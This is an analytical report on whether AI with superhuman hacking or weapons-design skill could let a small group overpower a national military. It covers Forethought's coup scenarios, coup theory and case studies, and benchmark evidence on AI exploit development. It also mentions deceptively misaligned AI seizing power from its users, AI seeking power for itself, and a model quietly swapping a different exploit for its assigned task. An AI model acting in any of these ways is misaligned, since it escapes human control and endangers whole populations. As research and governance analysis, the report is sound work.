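# AI hacking and weapons development as means for a small group to overpower a national military

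## The claim and the terms it uses

A national military is made up of many people who must be willing to follow orders, so anyone who wanted to take over a country by force has needed soldiers, or at least officers whom soldiers would follow. Some researchers in AI safety and AI governance argue that advanced AI could remove that need. AI systems far better than people at breaking into computers, or at designing and building weapons, might let a handful of people defeat or paralyse a state's armed forces without winning anyone over. Nobody has done this. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest statement of the argument and says it would take AI much more capable than any that existed at the time of writing.

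In this report, a *small group* is a handful of people, or one person, acting without the willing help of a large organisation. They may work in an AI company, in government, or outside both. To *overpower* a military is to leave it unable or unwilling to stop the group from taking and keeping political control, which does not require destroying it. *Superhuman* means better than the best human experts or teams at the same task, in quality, speed or scale. A group has *exclusive access* to a capability if the state, its rivals and the people who defend its networks cannot match that capability during the period that matters.

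### From world domination to one country's army

The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a single AI project might end up dictating the future. He called the advantage it would need a *decisive strategic advantage*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, defined this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The advantage comes from the gap between the leading project and the next one. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, that gap ran from a few months to a few years, which normally makes little difference. But if AI begins to improve itself at an accelerating rate, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental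 work. What counts as decisive also changes over time. A technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that now, according to the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*.

Bostrom's book listed six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control. Two of them, hacking and technology research, match the capabilities in the present claim, since he included technology research partly as a means of creating military force. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's next instalment, Bostrom counted an ability as super only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. "Better than the best human teams" is a much lower standard, because an AI could meet it and still face defenders whose AI was just as good.

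Bostrom also distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows why that matters. It employed 130,000 people at its peak, which 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites as an example of how much human labour large projects have needed. One member of Grace's reading group suggested that the United States could have used its early monopoly on the bomb to dominate the world. Grace found that plausible, but replied that it would have been hard for any small group involved to do it. The same member offered Cortés and Pizarro as proof that a few hundred men with better technology can bring down an empire. Others answered that disease had contributed greatly to the conquest and that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. If so, the conquistadors are a poor precedent for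 the claim here, which is about a small group succeeding without such allies.

In a dissent he contributed to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a lead still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Anyone who expects AI to give a small group such an advantage therefore needs to explain why AI is an unusual technology. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that greater intelligence leads to power at all. He suggested that a supercomputer might be like an elephant compared with a mouse, with a bigger brain but not in charge.

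Christiano's figure is for outcompeting the whole world. Overpowering one state's armed forces requires less, though the difference may be smaller than it sounds. All the frontier AI developers were American when Forethought published its report in April 2025, so the target could well be the US military.

Since then, writers have mostly applied the term to states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which automated AI research gives the leader a self-reinforcing advantage. The leader uses this advantage to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and then uses those weapons to neutralise its opponents easily. The paper adds that a state that won such a race might not remain internally stable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about that internal danger.

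### Two paths to a coup

Forethought names three things that could make coups easier. An AI workforce, including AI soldiers, might openly obey one leader. AI systems might be secretly loyal to whoever had arranged for it in their training. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence (hacking as a form of attack). The claim examined here covers only weapons development and hacking. These would be harder to separate from the other factors in practice because, according to Forethought, exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties easier to plant.

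The AI they have in mind outperforms top human experts for the same amount of computation. They estimate that if such systems ran as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford millions or billions of copies by 2030. Much of the argument depends on this quantity of skilled labour, which nobody would have to recruit or persuade.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its makers did not intend. An *exploit* is a method, often a short program, for using that flaw. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the people responsible for fixing it do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to repair it. Once they find it, they can issue a repair, called a *patch*, and the exploit stops working on every machine that installs it. A store of zero-days can therefore lose its value over time, and defenders can use the same skills as attackers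 to find flaws. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that AI was already being used to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions.

Forethought's hacking path starts from a military that has widely deployed fully autonomous weapons, machines that select and attack targets without a person directing each action. A group with far better cyber capability than anyone else finds vulnerabilities in many of these systems and attacks them all at once. It disables some, seizes control of others, and uses the seized systems to stage the coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out in a footnote that most kinds of attack only destroy an enemy's military power, whereas a cyberattack can also transfer it to the attacker.

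Hacking thousands of weapons at the same moment may be possible if the weapons share flaws, though the paper acknowledges that it sounds far-fetched. If one AI project is well ahead in military research, its systems may design most of the military's machines. Under time pressure, they may reuse the same software throughout, so that a few vulnerabilities compromise most of the machines. In the paper's illustration, a president is one of a handful of officials with access to the most advanced cyber tools. When the legislature resists, the president hacks the army's robots and imposes martial law with the ones that still work.

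All of this assumes that armies have robot soldiers. Forethought says that the systems of 2025 were neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for a coup by hacking. The same report also describes a use of hacking that needs no autonomous weapons. In that scenario, a group of officers hacks an AI adviser that most of the military relies on and makes it tell everyone that the army already supports the coup. The soldiers are human and armed, but they stand aside because they believe the outcome is already settled. Hacking could help a coup in this way well before any army fields robot soldiers, but the coup would still depend on what people believe and decide, and AI was supposed to remove that dependence.

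The other path, which Forethought calls a rapid, secret build-out of military force, does not require the state to have automated anything. Raising a private army today takes many people a long time, and some of them would talk, so the authorities would step in long before the force became dangerous. Forethought argues that AI could make the process both faster and easier to keep secret. AI from a single project might put more mental labour into weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once machines can also do physical work, they could design and make weapons with no human participants, and so with no whistleblowers. The force would not need to match the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

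Their illustration is a company that automates its own research, replaces its staff, earns and raises trillions of dollars, and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government moves to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones, which neutralise the country's leading officials and officers. The money, factories and robots are in plain view, and only the final conversion to weapons comes as a surprise. The scenario depends on speed and on a government that watches the company grow without seeing it as a potential army. A variant in which a head of state abuses military procurement to equip a personal guard relies more on concealment.

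80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that ranks this among the world's most pressing problems, repeats both paths and calls the secret build-up "even more sci-fi" than the rest. It also notes that no single government makes all the world's important decisions, so seizing one government may fall far short of anything like Bostrom's world domination.

### The argument in five premises

Forethought does not set out its reasoning as a numbered argument. The following list is this text's reconstruction, and it covers both paths.

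1. **AI surpasses the best human teams at hacking or at weapons development.** Either one will do, though each leads down a different path.
2. **A small group has exclusive access to that capability.** If the armed forces, or several rival companies, have something equally good, the group has gained no edge.
3. **The group can turn the capability into military effect.** A hacker has to reach systems that soldiers depend on and then stop them or commandeer them. A weapons designer needs materials, factories and a force that works outside the laboratory.
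4. **The effect is enough to overpower the armed forces.** Embarrassing them, or blinding them for an afternoon, is not enough. The group has to take political control and keep it.
5. **The state cannot respond in time.** Responding could mean patching, disconnecting equipment, arresting the plotters, cutting off their electricity or simply fighting back with whatever remains.

The conclusion depends on all five. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the previous ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 17 per cent (0.7⁵). The 70 per cent figure is invented, but many sceptics reason this way. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Steckler, a former US Army company commander, writes about AI that seizes power for itself. Steckler grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that the worst cases are improbable because they require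 a series of unlikely steps.

Forethought could reply that the steps are linked. It expects progress to speed up once AI can automate AI research, and thinks the dangerous capabilities might all appear around the same time and inside one project. Premise 2 would then follow from premise 1, and fast enough progress would support premise 5. This seems right, but it supports premise 3 much less, because that premise depends on factories, supplies, and what the military has chosen to automate or connect to a network. A reader could accept everything Forethought says about the speed of AI research and still think the argument fails at premise 3.

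### Who the small group might be

The premises bear differently on different people, depending on what they control already.

Leaders of an AI company already control the AI, since they decide who may use the strongest models and how to allocate computing power. Forethought worries that a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and adds that nothing in 2025 obliged companies to disclose how capable their internal models were. These leaders are closest to satisfying premise 2. Premise 3 is harder for them because they command no troops and own no arsenal, which is why the build-out story centers on a chief executive.

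Officials, meaning heads of state, senior officers and the people who run secret programmes, start with lawful authority over parts of the armed forces and over what those forces buy. They can demand access to advanced AI on grounds of national security, and may also come to own hacking systems outright. The US Army is trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries, according to documents obtained by The Intercept and described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). Officials in a settled democracy lack troops who will obey an illegal order. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that American military personnel are very strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect the same of one another, so a president plotting a coup would get little help from them. The claim does not cover a general whose troops would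 follow illegal orders anyway, because such a general does not need superhuman AI.

Outsiders, such as a criminal gang, a militant movement or a lone programmer, start with neither the AI nor the army. They have to use commercially available AI, steal something better, or run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Defenders can download the same models, so outsiders have trouble satisfying premise 2 unless they steal a better one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* stated in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, though that might reflect only the current state of the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, however, raises the possibility that a non-state actor could build an automated military from scratch. Forethought sees the biggest risks as coming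 from AI executives, heads of state and military officials.

One person can also hold more than one of these positions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government appointee runs a single national AI project, with a company chief's control over the models and an official's access to the armed forces. Such a person would have almost everything the five premises require.

### Neighbouring dangers

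Steckler's essay is about AI that seeks power for itself. It describes three ways such an AI could gain physical force: taking over the existing arsenal, building a new one, or getting militaries to stand down. People using AI would have the same three routes, so much of the evidence about them applies to both cases. The cases differ in who intends the takeover and who rules afterwards. A borderline case is a coup whose leaders rely on *deceptively misaligned* AI, systems that pretend to share their users' aims. Forethought thinks such a coup might well succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the people who had used it. Up to that point, the coup fits the claim examined here.

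The claim is about a group coming to rule a country, so terrorism that only does harm falls outside it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for "rogue actors to cause catastrophe". A group might well cause a catastrophe and still be far from governing a country. Domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, as noted in the *Decisive strategic advantage* entry. Blackmail is a borderline case. Suppose a group shows that it can do enormous damage and demands the government's resignation. The case counts if the army holds back for fear of the consequences and the group takes office and stays there, because the group has made the armed forces unwilling to stop it. It does not count if the group settles for money or the release of prisoners.

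In a war between states, each side is a large organisation backed by soldiers and taxpayers. The hacking agents that Biddle describes are meant for such wars, and using them against a foreign army would not make their operators a small group in the sense used here. The aftermath of a successful coup could be harder to classify. Forethought suggests that whoever seized the country at the frontier of AI development could go on to control the rest of the world. This would look like conquest by a great power to people abroad, but the conquering government might consist of a few people and their machines.

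## What it takes to overpower a national military

The fourth premise is that the group's hacking or weapons are enough to overpower the armed forces. That could happen in at least five ways, some of which require far more force than others.

### Five outcomes

The most literal way to overpower a military is to *destroy* it by killing soldiers or wrecking equipment until no organised force remains. This takes firepower on the scale of a major war, used faster than units can scatter. It counts as success if the group can then govern, but the group will have destroyed the forces a government normally relies on to guard its borders and put down revolts.

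*Disabling* a military leaves its people and weapons in place but stops them from working together, for instance by cutting communications or fuel supplies. This requires much less violence than destroying them, but the effect is temporary. Soldiers without a network still have rifles and trucks, and their officers can send messengers. Disabling a military is enough to overpower it only if the effect lasts until the group is so firmly in power that the military does not fight once it recovers.

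*Taking control* of the military lets the group use its forces. The group has to get commanders and their troops to obey, though with autonomous weapons it might break into the software instead. Controlling part of the military is enough if that part can hold off the rest.

Coups usually rely on *keeping the army from intervening*. A small force seizes the president and the ministries while most of the army stays in its barracks. The plotters can be heavily outnumbered as long as few units oppose them. This counts as success if the army goes on to obey the new rulers.

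Finally, a group might *force the government to yield* while the army is intact and ready to fight. It would need a credible threat that the government could neither bear nor remove by finding those responsible. Blackmail counts as overpowering the military only if the group takes office and stays there.

All five can therefore count as overpowering a military, but the outcome of most of them depends partly on what soldiers decide. Only destroying the military, or controlling the machines that do the fighting, would come close to freeing a small group from that dependence.

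### Joining the side that will win

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studies how soldiers decide which side to take in a coup, using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They felt responsible for their men and wanted to be on the winning side. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, describes two older views that Singh rejects: that a coup is like a battle, which the more competent side wins, and that it is like an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

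Singh therefore describes a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Hardly anyone in an army wants a civil war, so each officer tries to guess which side the rest will join, and joins it too. Plotters try to manipulate that guess, a tactic Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. They seize a broadcasting station and announce that the army already supports them. On AXRP, Davidson described another tactic from the book, in which the plotters call the top commanders together, tell them that everybody present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

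A small example shows how much expectations can matter. Suppose an army has 20 brigades, the plotters command two of them, and the government falls if at least eight take part in the coup. Each of the other 18 commanders gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 3 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. If a commander thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, joining is worth

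*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.75.

Now suppose that the plotters hold the television station, no general contradicts them, and every commander puts the chance of success at 80 per cent. Joining is worth 0.2, so all 18 join and the government falls. If a respected general denounces the coup on the radio and the estimate drops to 60 per cent, joining is worth −0.6 and the commanders stay out. The plotters then have only two of the eight brigades they need, so the coup fails, although everyone has the same weapons as before and every commander thought it would probably succeed.

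The threshold of eight assumes that a good part of the army would fight for the government. If only one brigade would, the plotters' two brigades might be enough without any recruits. Davidson similarly says that 10 per cent of a military could carry out a coup if the other 90 per cent did nothing.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) puts the same logic into a general model. A coup succeeds if *A*, the share of potential participants who join, is at least θ, the strength of the regime. It fails even if everyone joins when θ is above 1, and succeeds even if nobody joins when θ is zero or less. In between, the outcome depends on how many take part, which depends on what each potential participant believes.

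In these terms, the strongest claim about AI is that technology could reduce θ to zero in a state that is now strong. The group's machines would replace the brigades it lacks or disable the defenders, and no commander's choice would affect the outcome. Technology could also make a conventional coup easier, for example by reducing the number of brigades needed from eight to four or by convincing commanders that the coup has already succeeded.

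Baker and colleagues assume that nobody knows θ, the regime's strength, exactly. Each person sees a noisy signal of it and joins if the regime looks weak enough. They acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to such models' predictions about behavior. Still, the assumption points to a problem for anyone with a secret weapon. Officers cannot take a capability into account until they know about it, so a group that wants to win by changing expectations has to reveal its advantage, and probably demonstrate it, while the state can still react.

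Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it leaves out authority. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. Some senior generals sympathised, and in the first hours undecided officers seemed to be leaning towards the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself, after which no one of importance could support it. In Germany in July 1944, the officers who tried to kill Hitler kept assuring their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but the claim lost credibility once it emerged that Hitler was alive. A defender of Singh could argue that the emperor's intervention and the news about Hitler mattered because they changed what officers expected. That may be right, but authority would still be one of the main things that shape expectations.

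Broadcasts may also be becoming less effective. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a major television station, in line with Singh's analysis, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reported that armed men in Benin announced on state television on 7 December 2025 that they had seized control, but the government regained it a day later. Regional forces and the Nigerian air force had intervened, according to the military magazine ADF. Plotters may therefore have to persuade or deter foreign militaries as well as their own.

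### The record of coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced the dataset that researchers most often use to count coups, and Powell and Thyne have updated it since. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Voice of America's *By The Numbers* reports that the dataset contained 492 attempts from 1950 to 3 October 2023, of which 245 succeeded.

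Powell and Thyne updated the data again on 29 August 2026 to add an attempt in Niger that day, and announced that substantial revisions would follow, so the 2023 totals are not final. Hundreds of soldiers attacked an airbase in Niger's capital, and loyal forces retook it within hours, according to state media quoted in The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which counts differently, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. By that count, about 54 per cent of the coups that got under way succeeded, or 41 per cent if conspiracies are included.

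People mostly launch coups when they think they can win, so a success rate of about half does not mean that anyone who tried would have an even chance. Of Powell and Thyne's 492 attempts, 220 were in Africa and 146 in Latin America, compared with 17 in Europe. Powell told VOA that coups had become increasingly limited to the world's poorest countries. The record therefore offers little direct evidence about a military like that of the United States.

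Powell and Thyne count only coup attempts by people with formal ties to the national government, and exclude rebellions and takeovers led by foreign powers. Because all 492 attempts involved insiders, the dataset cannot be used to estimate how often outsiders with superior technology would succeed.

### The Wagner mutiny

The Wagner Group was a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered units like his to sign contracts that would bring them under its control. On the night of 23 June, Prigozhin mutinied and sent his men back into Russia. They occupied the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don with almost no resistance, and a column set off for Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way. Prigozhin said it got within 200 kilometres of the capital. He turned the column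 back on the evening of 24 June, after the president of Belarus brokered a deal.

Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 fighters, though outside estimates were lower. Russia had more than a million people under arms, but most of its combat troops were in Ukraine, and few of those at home seemed eager to shoot at Wagner. For about a day, a fairly small force kept a very large army from intervening effectively. It is hard to know how much of this was due to sympathy, confusion or distance.

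But the army did not join him either. No senior commander publicly took his side, and General Sergei Surovikin, whom many regarded as his ally, recorded a video asking the fighters to stop. Prigozhin never made the announcement that Singh's theory calls for. He said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff but denied staging a coup, so officers who liked him had no new government to join. He gave up before it was clear whether the troops around Moscow would fight.

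Prigozhin's 2023 mutiny is evidence that a small force can achieve a lot while a state hesitates. It is much weaker evidence that a small group could use AI to overpower a national military, because Prigozhin had thousands of armed men willing to follow him and still controlled only one city for a day.

### South Korea's martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea started from the opposite position, as the lawful commander-in-chief of an army of several hundred thousand. Late on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on television, and soldiers went to the National Assembly, some by helicopter. The constitution allowed the Assembly to end martial law by majority vote. Staff barricaded the doors, crowds gathered outside, and some members climbed the fence to get in. About two and a half hours after the announcement, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to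 lift martial law. Yoon complied before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

Several hundred soldiers at one building might have been enough to stop that vote, at least for the night. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon had ordered him by phone to drag the members out and that he had not done so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital's defence command testified that he had told reinforcements to wait across the river. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

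Yoon was not trying to overpower the army, and since he was the executive, his attempt falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup. But it shows that formal command does little to guarantee obedience when soldiers doubt an order. The soldiers' motives are less clear. Officers later said that the orders had seemed wrong or illegal, which fits the view that principles matter in a coup. But the officers said this when prosecutors were already pursuing those responsible, and they may also have sensed on the night that Yoon was going to lose, as Singh would expect.

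Soldiers can defeat an illegal order by doing very little, and a small group with no lawful authority would presumably meet more resistance than Yoon did. Forethought describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Replacing soldiers with machines that obeyed whoever controlled them would remove that check.

### Holding a country

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its plotters hold power for at least seven days. For the claim about AI to hold, a small group would have to keep control for much longer. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that took power by force but eventually handed it back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it governed.

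Military planners have tried to estimate how many people it takes to control a territory. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, compared past operations in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) and found that the British had used about 20 members of the security forces for every 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. In 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps adopted that figure as a rule of thumb in their counterinsurgency manual, while warning that the right number depended heavily on the situation. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so the ratio implied a force of

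25,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 500,000.

The American-led coalition took Baghdad in about three weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. It had roughly 150,000 troops in Iraq after the invasion.

The rule rests on thin evidence. Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) examined 171 campaigns since the First World War and found that denser forces tended to do better, but found no support for a threshold at 20 per 1,000. The ratio also depends on which forces and which residents are counted. Local police may be more effective than foreign infantry, and a revolt confined to one province does not require troops everywhere. No one knows how to adjust the ratio for drones or automated surveillance. The rule is best read as a sign that occupying a hostile country can take far more people than defeating its army.

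Coup leaders usually don't have to build new institutions, because they inherit the police, the civil service and the army, and people go on obeying the officials they obeyed before. In Iraq, the occupation authority dissolved the army in May 2003 and had to build another. A small group that destroyed a military would face the same difficulty, with far fewer people to call on. A group that wins without soldiers' consent may therefore have more work to do afterwards than one that takes power in a coup.

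Davidson argues that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation a junta needs. Forethought likewise argues that automated workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. Such automation would solve the problem of holding power, but it would have to extend across much of the economy and government, which requires far more than an advantage in hacking or weapons design.

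### What an outsider lacks

This suggests an objection to the comparison with coups. The small forces that have carried out coups were led by people who were already part of the state. Other officers knew them, owed them favours, and could imagine serving under them. Singh found that coups led by senior generals were more likely to succeed than those led by junior officers, since generals have more influence over what everyone else believes. High political office may not be enough by itself. According to VOA, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia of Senegal failed in 1962 because he could not win the support of the military. A technology executive who announced that the army was now behind him would have trouble sounding credible, even if he had powerful drones.

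In the case of the 20 brigades, if commanders expected only half as much from an outsider's victory (0.5 instead of 1), they would join only when *p* exceeded 3 ÷ 3.5, or about 86 per cent. They would also start from a lower estimate of *p*, since each would expect the others to resist.

An outside group could try to gain legitimacy by working through a minister or a general, but then it would need the kind of ally that AI was supposed to replace. It could also fake support by hacking military communications or an AI adviser that officers trust. This might work for a few hours, though in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt the president needed only a phone to contradict the plotters.

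Singh's theory also provides the better reply to the objection. If officers join the side they expect to win, even when they dislike it, a group that had visibly defeated the best units sent against it might win over the others without having any legitimacy. This works only if the demonstration is overwhelming and the officers do not conclude that they could still win by resisting together. For a president or a defence minister, who starts with some authority, a modest technical advantage might be enough to win over a divided army. Company leaders and outsiders would need something much closer to the case in which θ is zero.

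## Superhuman hacking and what has been measured

The hacking path to a coup depends on AI that is better than the best human teams at breaking into computers. Hacking takes several skills, and AI has improved more at some than at others. An attacker has to find flaws in software, develop exploits for them, chain many steps to get from one machine to the rest of a network, and avoid detection throughout. Against a national military, the attacker would also have to do this in a great many places at once.

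Much of the public evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own software before attackers had anything similar.

### Finding flaws

An AI might find flaws that the best researchers had searched for and missed, which would make it superhuman in quality. It might also find ordinary flaws much faster than people can, and in many more programs.

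The evidence for speed and scale is strong. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Anthropic estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity. Anthropic and independent security firms reviewed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587, or 91 per cent.

People repair flaws much more slowly than AI finds them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about 12 per cent. The maintainers know about the rest, so those are no longer zero-days, but anyone who found the same flaws independently could still exploit them.

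It is harder to say whether the model finds flaws that people or earlier AI could not. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). At 21 notable organisations, high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking a system at its owner's request) in under three weeks. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so these organisations were also searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known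 flaw is easier than finding a new one.

The best counterexample is curl, a code library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos. Alternatively, curl may have had too few flaws left for the test to distinguish a strong model from a superhuman one. Either way, careful defenders seem able to find and fix most of the flaws that a given generation of AI can detect.

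The next generation of models may find vulnerabilities that the last one missed, as Firefox's record suggests. Mozilla, which makes the browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Mozilla's engineers kept using successive Claude models to repair Firefox throughout 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery figures. A group with a model one generation ahead of its target's might therefore find a way into software that the target had good reason to think was free of vulnerabilities.

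Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos rediscovered 89.6 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Somebody had already found every flaw in that test, so a high score cannot show that the model is better than people. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. This finding also doesn't compare Mythos with the best human researchers.

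### Turning flaws into exploits

An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit to take control of a machine. Modern software has several layers of protection, and an exploit often has to combine multiple flaws to get through them. Writing exploits used to be a scarcer skill than finding flaws, and AI has improved at it very quickly.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The people who had seen little difference between the two models were relying on an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models were already near the maximum score.

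Anthropic's own comparison shows a larger jump. Its earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's *JavaScript engine*, the component that runs programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

Speed matters because a patch reveals the flaw it repairs, so attackers can study the patch and target anyone who has not installed it. Anthropic tested Mythos on flaws in Firefox and in the Windows *kernel*, the core of the operating system, that had become public in January and February. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the first Windows exploit took 31 minutes. The model crashed the system using 18 of the 21 Windows flaws and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours.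 It also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. An organisation that takes a month to install patches would be exposed for nearly the whole month.

The leading scores on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, rose quickly. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could run arbitrary code by exploiting 21 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 by exploiting two. By September, OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100 per cent. OpenAI counted the best of five attempts at each flaw, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

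OpenAI also warned that the score might be inflated, because Astra could have learned about these flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 severe flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

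### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI has a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working zero-day exploits.
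- It can devise and carry out novel cyberattacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

A *hardened* system has extra protection against attack. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, just below Critical. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later with tighter limits on advanced hacking.

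The most direct evidence comes from two tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are other AI agents that work on parts of the task.

In the browser test, Astra found several zero-days and broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several flaws and develop an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The browser attack required someone to open a file in the browser, and the operating-system attack required an account on the machine.

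Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, tried Astra on a wider range of targets. Its FrontierCyber suite uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 per cent), compared with 34 (15 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in widely used software and in mobile devices. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the Elite category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

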